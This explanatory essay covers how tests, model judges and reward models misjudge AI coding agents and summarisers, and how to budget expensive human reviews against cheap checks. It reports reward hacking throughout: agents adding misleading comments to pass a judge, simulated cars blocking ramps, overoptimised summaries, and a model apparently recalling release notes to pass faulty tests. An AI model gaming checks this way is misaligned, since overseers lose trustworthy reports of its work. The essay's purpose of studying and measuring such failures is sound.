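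METR repeated the analysis with a more lenient standard, which reduces the effect of fussy reviewing. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer put it at least about 80% of the way to being ready to merge. Around 85% of the human patches met this standard. Without any adjustment, the AI patches' success rate was still 23.8 points below their test score, so excessive strictness about final details can't explain most of the gap. The tests do seem to overstate how many patches maintainers would want, but the overstatement could reasonably be half of METR's figure or somewhat above it.

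### Correct patches that fail the tests

METR gave two reasons for assuming that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. First, human experts had screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes. Second, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

An audit of the same benchmark seems to contradict this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 82 of the problems (59.4%).

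In 49 of the 82, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned. A working patch would fail if it gave the function another name. In 26 others, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one human patch had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one. The remaining seven had miscellaneous faults.

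The difference between 59.4% and 3.7% comes largely from how the two teams chose their cases. Models often fail a problem whose tests reject correct work, so a set of frequently failed problems has a high share of faulty tests. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Even this minimum is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier.

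The 1 in 27 is also a weak estimate. The patches came from a pilot and a later check rather than a random draw, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counted issues where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. METR's count therefore leaves out faulty tests where the agent's patch really was wrong or where a maintainer would reject a working patch for its style, which lowers its figure.

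False rejections would reduce the 24-point gap. Suppose the agents failed all of the 16.4% of problems with faulty tests, and 58% of those failing patches were good, the same share as among passing patches. Then METR would have missed between nine and ten good patches per 100 attempts, and the test score would overstate the agents' performance by about 15 points. This is a fairly extreme case, and the faults may be less common in the three projects that METR studied. Even in this case, the tests would still wrongly pass 24 patches per 100 attempts, and the gap would be smaller only because false rejections offset some of those errors in the score.

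A pass on a faulty test can also be a warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which it had evidently seen in training. If the invoicing company finds a hidden test that no honest repair could pass, it should record which agents pass it.

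### Faults in replacement benchmarks

OpenAI had recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

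Some of these faults could instead let an incomplete fix pass, because the tests covered so little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and a researcher. The 30% figure therefore combines faults that lower scores with faults that raise them, and it can't be used to correct a model's score in either direction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

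Mathematics benchmarks can have similar problems, even when a program only has to compare an answer with a stored one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians had written and reviewed. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

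The most likely explanation for this difference is that the 2024 reviewers missed many errors that later reviewers found with the help of stronger models. A low error rate from an expensive check may therefore mean only that the check wasn't thorough enough. Selection can't explain the difference as it did for SWE-bench Verified, because the 2024 reviewers drew their sample at random. The later addition of the hardest problems, known as Tier 4, can't explain it either, because the revision affected 38% of those problems and 43% of the rest. However, the benchmark had grown in other ways since 2024, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors.

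Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version were higher across the board. Removing problems accounts for some of that rise. A model that had solved 20 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, and none of the seven that the institute removed, would go from 40% to 47% without solving any more problems. The ranking of the models stayed much the same. Tests with many faults can therefore still rank models correctly when the faults affect all of them about equally. The invoicing company could use its hidden tests to compare the agent before and after the penalty, but only if training has not changed how often the tests are wrong.

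## How training can spoil a check that was accurate before

A check's error rates apply to the patches the company measured them on. Training changes the patches, and whatever earns a high score becomes more common, including bad patches that the score doesn't penalise.

Suppose the company wants to use a model judge in the training reward and first compares the judge's verdicts with those of its engineers on 100 patches. The judge passes 65. The engineers accept 60 of those and reject five, in which the agent left the wrong total in place and added a comment confidently explaining why it was right. Both reject the other 35, so they agree on 95 patches. Training then eliminates the kinds of patch the judge rejects, and the agent produces only the two kinds it passes, still in a ratio of 60 to 5. Of the next 100 patches, about 92 are good and eight are bad, and the judge passes them all. Although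 the judge has not changed, its false acceptance rate has risen from 5 in 40 (12.5%) to 100%, because the only bad patches left are the kind it accepts.

The agent improved in this case. But if misleading comments are easier to learn than repairs, half of the new patches might contain one. The judge would still pass every patch, but the share of good patches would have fallen from 60% to 50%.

### A correlation that breaks down

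Laidlaw and colleagues would call only the fall to 50% reward hacking. Their definition starts from a "reference policy", a system whose behaviour resembles what the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. ("Policy" is the usual term for a model's way of choosing its outputs.) Reward hacking then has two conditions:

1. On the reference policy's outputs, the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r.
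2. A policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward on average than the reference policy does.

If we treat the engineers' verdicts as the true reward, the judge's scores correlated with it at r = 0.90 on the first 100 patches. The second condition is hard to meet, because an agent that exploits the judge in 8% of its patches is not reward hacking in this sense if it used to write far more bad patches. The company therefore has to track the judge's error rates as well as the agent's overall quality.

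Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated environments. In one, a few self-driving cars could influence the traffic around them. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Under ordinary driving, the two were correlated. After training on speed, the cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting. The penalty for commuting time grew about 25-fold. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but optimising it pushed the true reward below the reference policy's level.

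They also proved a limit on the damage:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. χ² measures how far the outputs have moved. It is the average, over the new outputs, of how many times likelier each has become, minus one. In both cases of the judge example, the proxy reward rises by the same amount, from 65% of patches passing to 100%. When the two kinds of passing patch stay in the same proportion, χ² is 0.54, and the formula guarantees that at least 82% of the new patches are good. When misleading comments spread to half the patches, χ² is 4.4 and the guarantee drops to just under 50%. The same measured accuracy and the same rise in reward can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on how far training has moved the agent. The guarantee also covers only the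 engineers' verdicts, because r comes from those verdicts.

### Labellers as the more expensive check

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early OpenAI experiment that used people as the check outside the reward. The team used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on paid labellers' comparisons of pairs of summaries. To see how far they could push this training, they trained a range of models with weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the starting model. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those the posts' writers had supplied.

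Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less, while the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Tests on fixed summaries hinted at where a reward model and people might disagree. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked how often one of their larger reward models scored the edited version higher and how often a separate group of people preferred it. The reward model favoured the edited version 82.8% of the time and the people 84.1%. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% and 76.4%. A model trained on this reward can gain by writing more, and the trained models did write longer summaries. But Stiennon and colleagues did not show that length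 caused the later decline, which they measured with an earlier reward model.

A check that is never trained on can also lose accuracy when a model is trained against a related check. The team also examined ROUGE, an automatic score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE was not part of this reward. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the models before reinforcement learning, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the trained model. Some of that drop may have occurred because the trained model's summaries were harder to tell apart.

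The labellers were themselves a proxy for the researchers' idea of a good summary. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

### Measuring the rise and fall

Human labels are too expensive to map such a curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model against each proxy while recording the gold score.

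They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method moves the outputs, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL = average over outputs y from π of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

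It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gave. For best-of-n it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R then followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and between proxies. The constant a determines the early gain, and b determines how quickly that gain erodes. Scores are measured in standard deviations of gold scores, with zero set at the initial model's average.

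Take an invented case of best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, and suppose that the proxy score simply equals d.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from (n) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 150 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/2b = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 5. Someone who saw only the proxy would think the answers at d = 4 were four times as good as those at d = 1, though the gold model rates them the same. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to one question, which nobody would generate in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, its gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

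KL distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further in KL for the same effect. The reinforcement learning formula also fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. The best-of-n formula has better support than most fitted curves, because the team chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000.

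Gold scores were higher and declined less when the proxy was larger or trained on more data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier, at least with the settings tested.

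Noise alone can't produce the fall. If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score keeps rising, on average by half as much as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. A fixed discount on the judge's scores would correct for noise at the invoicing company, but not for a reversal, where a higher score means a worse patch.

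### More comparisons and repeated retraining

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

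Their theoretical argument treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, for large N. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers. In this model, the gain from optimisation therefore cannot exceed

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

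where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the initial model cannot raise this limit, and a real proxy may do harm.

The curve explained 97–99% of the variation when the gold model's labels were exact, and about 95% when random noise reversed a third of them. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and used no human preferences. They used the gold scores to find each peak, so a developer who sees only the proxy would not know where to stop.

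Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs is a common remedy. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if a and b stay constant, splitting a distance d into k rounds with a new reward model in each should add b·d·log k to the gold score. The second round would add 0.69bd, the third 0.41bd and the fourth 0.29bd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The decline in gold score shrank from round to round but did not vanish, and most variants gained little after the third. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Continuing from the previous round's language model was risky because the model often failed to recover from exploits it had learned early. These results give the invoicing company a reason to have engineers judge patches from the newly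 trained agent, which would also test whether the old calibration still holds.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. But much of the detailed evidence comes from experiments that treated another model's output as the truth.

### What a gold reward model cannot show

A gold reward model can be used to measure how far the proxy is from the gold model, but not how far the gold model is from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to do what the labellers want. If the gold model and the proxy both overvalue confident explanations, both scores can rise while people get worse answers. A falling gold score is therefore a useful warning, but a rising one is weaker evidence of success. In their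 language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the "true" reward for comparison, because with enough optimisation it could be hacked too.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) are more cautious about their gold model in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, calling it a "learned anchor". They studied judges that write out a verdict on which of two stories is better. The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with voters on 79% of unseen pairs of human-written stories. It then labelled pairs to train smaller judges, and each judge supplied the preferences for training a story-writing model.

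Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges matched the gold model's labels more often on fixed pairs of stories, at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, story-writers trained by verdict-only judges peaked higher in the gold model's ratings than those trained by reasoning judges. In five of the eight, the difference was too large for chance to easily explain, based on resampling the comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better story-writer when its accuracy was 79.2% than a later version of it did at 82.3%.

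It is unclear whether people would agree with the gold model about the stories. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family of models, so it may have favoured story-writers trained by similar judges. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's highest-rated checkpoint (a saved stage of training) opened with the same line. A different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the verdict-only side 42 times, which is no clear preference. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on fixed examples can fail to predict the result of training, as rated by the gold model, but it is little evidence about which judge produces better fiction.

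### Following reward models to human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark to predict how well a reward model will train a language model. To test its predictions, they trained nine copies of one 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 questions, and its copy learned from the resulting preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, then cast 12,190 votes.

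The untrained model was rated 1178, and the nine copies ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four copies scored below the untrained model, but by at most six points, which is within the margin of error. The reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated copy, while one with 7 billion produced a copy rated 1204. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the votes.

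The best predictor was plain accuracy, meaning how often a reward model agreed with past human votes on pairs of answers. Its correlation with the copies' ratings was 0.77. With nine reward models, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95, and even that is optimistic because Frick and colleagues compared many possible predictors. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings somewhat better than its average accuracy did. This makes sense if training exploits weaknesses, but it rests on the same nine reward models.

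Accuracy before training was thus a useful guide for Frick's team but a poor one for Raychev and colleagues. A difference in the outputs being judged may explain much of this. Frick's team trained on answers that the original model had written, so the reward models judged outputs much like those in the accuracy test. In Raychev's experiment, the story-writers kept producing new stories for the judges to compare, and these became less like the human-written stories used to measure the judges' accuracy. This explanation is only plausible, because the experiments also differ in subject and in who gave the final ratings. Still, it suggests that the company can put more trust in an old comparison when the agent's patches have changed little since then.

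Human votes are also a proxy. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, agreement with past votes predicted the adjusted ratings slightly less well, which suggests that voters were partly responding to presentation.

### When a check selects what the company keeps

A check can come under optimisation pressure even if it is never part of the reward. Suppose the company saves 20 versions of its agent during training, runs the hidden tests on each and releases the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n selection on the hidden tests, with n = 20.

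Even if all 20 versions really fix 70% of bugs, luck will make some look better. If the company tries each version on its own sample of 100 bugs, the winner will score about 79% on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the agent's success rate by about nine points. Testing the winner on a fresh sample of bugs would correct this error.

Testing on new bugs of the same kind would not correct a blind spot. Suppose some versions gain their lead by corrupting tax reports, which the hidden tests don't cover. Choosing by those tests favours the corrupting versions, and so would choosing by a second batch of similar tests. The second judge in Raychev's experiment was similarly limited because it was given only stories from the checkpoints that the gold model had rated highest, so it could not show whether the gold model had picked the right ones.

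A check is no longer held out once the company uses it to choose a version, set the penalty or decide when to stop training. The company can still use the hidden tests to choose among the 20 versions, but it then needs another check to judge the chosen version, preferably one that also examines the tax reports. It must not choose again whenever that check gives a disappointing result.

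## Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive checks

Each round of training changes the agent's patches, so the invoicing company has to keep checking how often its engineers agree with its hidden tests. One engineer's review of a patch costs $60, while a test run costs a few cents. The company cannot afford thousands of reviews, but it can combine many test results with a few reviews to estimate what share of all patches the engineers would accept.

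### Correcting a cheap average

Let g be 1 if a patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails. Let h be 1 if an engineer would accept the patch and 0 otherwise. The company runs the tests on N patches. It then draws a separate random sample of n patches and gets both a test result and a review for each. The *difference estimator* of the acceptance rate is

(mean of g over the N patches) + (mean of h − g over the n patches).

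If 60% of the N patches pass, and acceptance in the reviewed sample is 24 points below the pass rate, the estimate is 36%. On average the estimate is right however bad the tests are, because the second term removes the average error in the first. Bad tests only make it less precise. Its variance, the square of its standard error, is

Var(g)/N + Var(h − g)/n.

When an engineer's verdict h usually agrees with the test result g, h − g is nearly always zero and a few reviews are enough. The company would do better to ignore the tests if Var(h − g) is larger than Var(h).

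Let c_g be the cost of a test result and c_h the cost of a review. An extra dollar spent on tests reduces the variance by about Var(g)/(c_g N²), and an extra dollar spent on reviews reduces it by about Var(h − g)/(c_h n²). If one figure is larger, the company should move money towards it. The best division makes them equal, which gives

n/N = √(c_g Var(h − g) / (c_h Var(g))).

Because of the square root, a hundredfold rise in the price of a review reduces the best ratio of reviews to tests only tenfold.

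### Four ways to buy the same precision

Suppose 60% of patches pass the tests, and the engineers would accept 36% of all patches but none that fail the tests. The company wants a standard error of 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points. The number of reviews it needs is the variance per review divided by 0.03². The table treats test runs as free.

| Method | Variance per review | Reviews | Cost |
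|---|---|---|---|
| Review patches at random and ignore the tests | 0.2304 | 256 | $15,360 |
| Difference estimator | 0.1824 | 203 | $12,180 |
| Difference estimator with rescaled tests | 0.1440 | 160 | $9,600 |
| Review only patches that pass | 0.0864 | 96 | $5,760 |

The first variance is 0.36 × 0.64, the usual formula for a yes-or-no result. For the difference estimator, h − g is −1 for the 24% of patches that pass but would be rejected, and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.24 × 0.76. The third method replaces a pass with 0.6, the chance that an engineer accepts a passing patch, and leaves a fail at 0. The fourth saves the most because spending $60 to review a failing patch is a waste if engineers always reject it. The company reviews only passing patches and multiplies their acceptance rate by 0.6, the share of patches that pass.

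At 10 cents per test run, the formula gives a ratio of about 28 test results per review. The plain difference estimator then needs 212 reviews and about 6,000 test results, which cost $13,300 in total. If producing and testing another patch costs more than about 70 cents, this method is more expensive than reviewing at random. Counting the reviewed patches among the N makes the estimate more precise and raises that threshold.

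The cheapest method is accurate only if engineers would reject every failing patch. If they would accept 5% of them, the true acceptance rate is 0.36 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 38%, but the estimate stays at 36%. Reviewing more passing patches would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Some reviews therefore have to cover failing patches, as in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed mainly passing patches but also 31 failing ones. If the company's engineers review 60 failing patches and accept none, the 95% upper bound on acceptance among failures is about 5%, which limits the error to about 2 points. If they do accept 5%, the company can include the failures in its estimate. The most efficient division gives each group reviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. Here that means reviewing about 125 passing and 37 failing patches. The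 total of 162 is well above 96 but below the 262 that random reviewing would take.

### Varying the chance of review

The company could also vary the chance of review from patch to patch. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to do this. A cheap rater gives every output a score g, and an expensive rater also gives it a score h with probability π. A reviewed output contributes g + (h − g)/π to the average, and an unreviewed one contributes g. If a reviewed patch had a one-in-ten chance of review, its correction h − g is therefore counted ten times, to account for similar patches that were not reviewed. The estimate is unbiased as long as every output has some chance of review, a condition that the method of reviewing only passing patches breaks.

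If the chance is the same for every output, the best value is

p = √( (c_g/c_h) × MSE / (Var(h) − MSE) ),

where MSE is the average of (h − g)². The formula applies only if MSE is below Var(h) × c_h/(c_h + c_g). Otherwise the cheap scores are not worth using, and the evaluator should get an expensive score for every output.

With the raw test results, MSE is 0.24 and Var(h) is 0.2304, so by this rule the company should review everything. The difference estimator saved a fifth of the reviews on the same numbers because it uses a fixed number of reviews, so the tests' constant 24-point excess cancels out. Under this rule, each patch is chosen for review by a coin flip, and the excess adds noise to the estimate. Counting each pass as 0.6 removes the excess and lowers MSE to 0.144. At 10 cents a test, the best review rate is then about 5%, or 165 reviews among 3,100 patches.

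If the tests are more reliable on some patches than on others, a patch's chance of review should be proportional to the square root of the tests' expected squared error on it, and every patch whose expected error is above a certain threshold should get a review. For example, if the expected squared error is 0.16 on patches that touch the tax code and 0.01 on the rest, a tax patch should be four times as likely to get a review. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that varying the review rate this way helps most when outputs vary widely in difficulty. They also point out that the best rates depend on quantities nobody knows at the start, so the company would first need to review a random batch of patches to learn where its tests go wrong.

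### Using one calibration for several models

The company wants to compare several versions of its agent and would save money if it could use one batch of reviews for all of them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe a procedure for this in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, along with a test for when it fails. They call the expensive check the "oracle".

1. Every model answers the same prompts, and a cheap judge scores every answer.
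2. The oracle scores a small random share of one base model's answers.
3. A program fits a curve f that converts a judge's score into the oracle score to expect. The curve may never fall as the judge's score rises, and its average on the doubly scored answers must equal the oracle's average. An optional refinement also uses the length of the answer, since judges tend to overrate long ones.
4. The average of f over a model's answers estimates the oracle's average for that model. Where oracle scores exist, the evaluator adds the mean of the oracle score minus f, which makes this a difference estimator with f in place of g.
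5. For each new model, the oracle scores another 50 to 200 answers, and the evaluator tests whether the mean residual (oracle score minus f) is zero. If the model fails, the evaluator fits a new curve for it or declines to report an absolute score.

Fitting the curve is called *calibration*. It uses a small sample that went through both checks to learn how the cheap check's scores translate into the expensive check's verdicts. The last step tests *transport*, which is whether a calibration made on one model's outputs still holds for another's. Transport can fail even when both models get the same prompts, because they answer them in different ways. A newly trained agent counts as a new model for this purpose.

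An average is unbiased exactly when the mean residual is zero, but an agent can pass a test for a zero mean residual even when its average is biased. With the company's rescaled tests, 50 reviews would measure the mean residual with a standard error of 5.4 points, so an agent whose patches the tests overrate by 5 points would usually pass. With 200 reviews, the standard error would still be 2.7 points. Reporting a confidence interval for the mean residual is safer than reporting a pass or a fail. Errors can also cancel out in the mean, for instance if the tests overrate patches that corrupt tax reports and underrate clumsy but correct ones. Where that matters, Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing subgroups or score bands separately.

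### The experiment with five models

Landesberg and Narayan tried the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base model was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four setups were a second run of the same model, a larger Llama, and the base model with either a different system prompt (its standing instructions) or instructions to confuse and mislead the user. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the oracle was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score. Both scored answers from 0 to 1 using the same instructions.

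The calibration passed the transport test for three of the four new models. On the fourth, the misleading model, the mean residual was −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated its answers by almost a third of the scale. The paper states that this model still ranked last, with a "corrected value" of about 0.48 against about 0.75 for the others. The 0.48 is more likely the uncorrected estimate, because adding back 0.31 gives 0.79, which would have ranked the model first, and the procedure ranked models accurately overall.

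The paper measures accuracy as the share of pairs of models that the procedure puts in the right order. The abstract gives 99% for the setting that uses all the prompts, with oracle scores for 5% of them, and 94% as the average over all settings. But two appendices give 94% for the 5% setting. The main text matches the abstract and describes the average as more representative. Uncalibrated judge scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, so calibration added only a few percentage points. The five models make only ten pairs, four of which include the deliberately misleading model.

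Calibration helped much more with absolute scores, reducing the typical error by about 70%. It also corrected the confidence intervals. Nominal 95% intervals computed from raw judge scores never contained the oracle's average in 50 repetitions. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve contained it about 95% of the time, excluding the misleading model.

The paper reports a 14-fold saving, from $55 for scoring everything with GPT-5 to $4.05. The $4.05 excludes the transport tests. At the same prices, 200 extra GPT-5 scores for each of the four new models would add about $1.76 and reduce the saving to between 9- and 10-fold.

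Landesberg and Narayan derive a similar square-root rule, with the uncertainty of the calibration in place of Var(h − g). At the best division, the share of the variance that comes from calibration equals the share of the budget spent on oracle scores. In their example with 1,000 prompts and 50 oracle scores, calibration caused about 90% of the variance, but oracle scores took only about 44% of the budget. The best number of oracle scores was about 170, or 17% of the prompts instead of 5%. If one calibration serves several models, the best ratio of oracle scores to prompts grows with the square root of the number of models, so for five models it would be about 38%.

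All these results measure agreement with GPT-5. The paper assumes that the oracle is close enough to what people want and leaves the choice of oracle outside its statistical analysis. A second experiment used programming problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and unit tests as the oracle. The calibration failed on GPT-4o mini's own programs, which the judge overrated by 6.5 points. The invoicing company uses tests like these as its cheap check, so even with a perfect calibration it would have learned only how many patches pass tests.

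### When a judge saves nothing

Another way to use a cheap check is to measure its two error rates and correct for them, with the same formula that corrected the engineers' acceptance rate for their mistakes. Let s be the share of good outputs that a judge accepts, α the share of bad ones that it accepts, and θ the true share of good outputs. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked when this correction takes fewer human labels than checking outputs at random. Even with unlimited free judgments, it does so only if

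[θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (s − α)² < θ(1 − θ).

The gap s − α matters most because the correction divides by it, so a small gap magnifies every error in the measured rates. In the earlier comparison of 200 patches, half the patches were acceptable, and the tests passed 90% of those that engineers accepted and 30% of those they rejected. The left side is then 0.40 and the right side 0.25, so the company would need about 1.6 times as many reviews to measure the tests' error rates as to estimate the acceptance rate directly.

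Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers, which gave 56 pairings of a judge with another model. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Even an accurate judge did not always reduce the number. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

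With the price of the judge's own work included, the six favourable pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairings. A $60 review exceeds every threshold, but the calculation leaves out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure both error rates.

These results are evidence against this correction more than against cheap judges in general. On the same 200 patches, Var(h − g) is 0.19 and Var(h) is 0.25, so the difference estimator would need 24% fewer reviews than random reviewing. The correction uses only the two error rates from the reviews and ignores what share of the randomly sampled patches were good. Landesberg and Narayan also found the correction inefficient, with confidence intervals nine times as wide as those from their own calibration method. But when 30% of the calibration sample was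 good, instead of the natural 51%, their estimate was off by 0.14, while the correction had almost no bias. The correction would therefore suit a company whose agent has improved without making new kinds of mistake, though the company may have no way to know whether that is the case.

Choi and colleagues also tested a cheaper method that needs no judge, in which they grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group. This works even if the model is overconfident, because the confidence scores are used only to group the answers. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample of the same size. Dividing the labels equally between groups raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the answers were in a few large groups.

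### Checking more as evidence accumulates

All the calculations so far fix the number of reviews in advance. After release, the company might prefer to review a few patches each week and look harder when something seems wrong. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this because repeating them raises too many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluated the common practice of running a test at the 5% level after every new observation. On streams of data in which nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

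Li's alternative keeps a running score, called wealth, for each combination of topic and quality, such as helpfulness in creative writing. Wealth starts at 1 and changes with a series of bets that quality has fallen by more than a set margin. If quality has not fallen that far, wealth cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however often anyone checks it. With 30 combinations, Li raised the alarm threshold from 10 to 300 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at one in ten.

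A cheap judge scores every output, and the chance of an expensive score rises with the evidence:

π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × min(wealth/threshold, 1).

With a minimum rate π₀ of 2%, the company would review about 2% of patches while wealth stays near 1, 12% at a wealth of 30, and about half at 150. The rate depends on accumulated evidence that includes the expensive scores, because the cheap judge may miss the fault that is spreading.

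Li tested this method on assistant answers and on summaries, with simulated drops in quality that the cheap judge could not detect. The method cost 21–28% as much as giving every output an expensive score, compared with 43% for giving expensive scores to a fixed 30% of outputs. It took longer to detect the drop, and when the drop was faint it did no better than a fixed rate of equal cost. A version with a 2% minimum missed most of the drops because it collected too few expensive scores to accumulate much evidence. The monitor also needed separate scores for each topic, because when Li pooled the topics, it never detected a mild drop confined to one of them.

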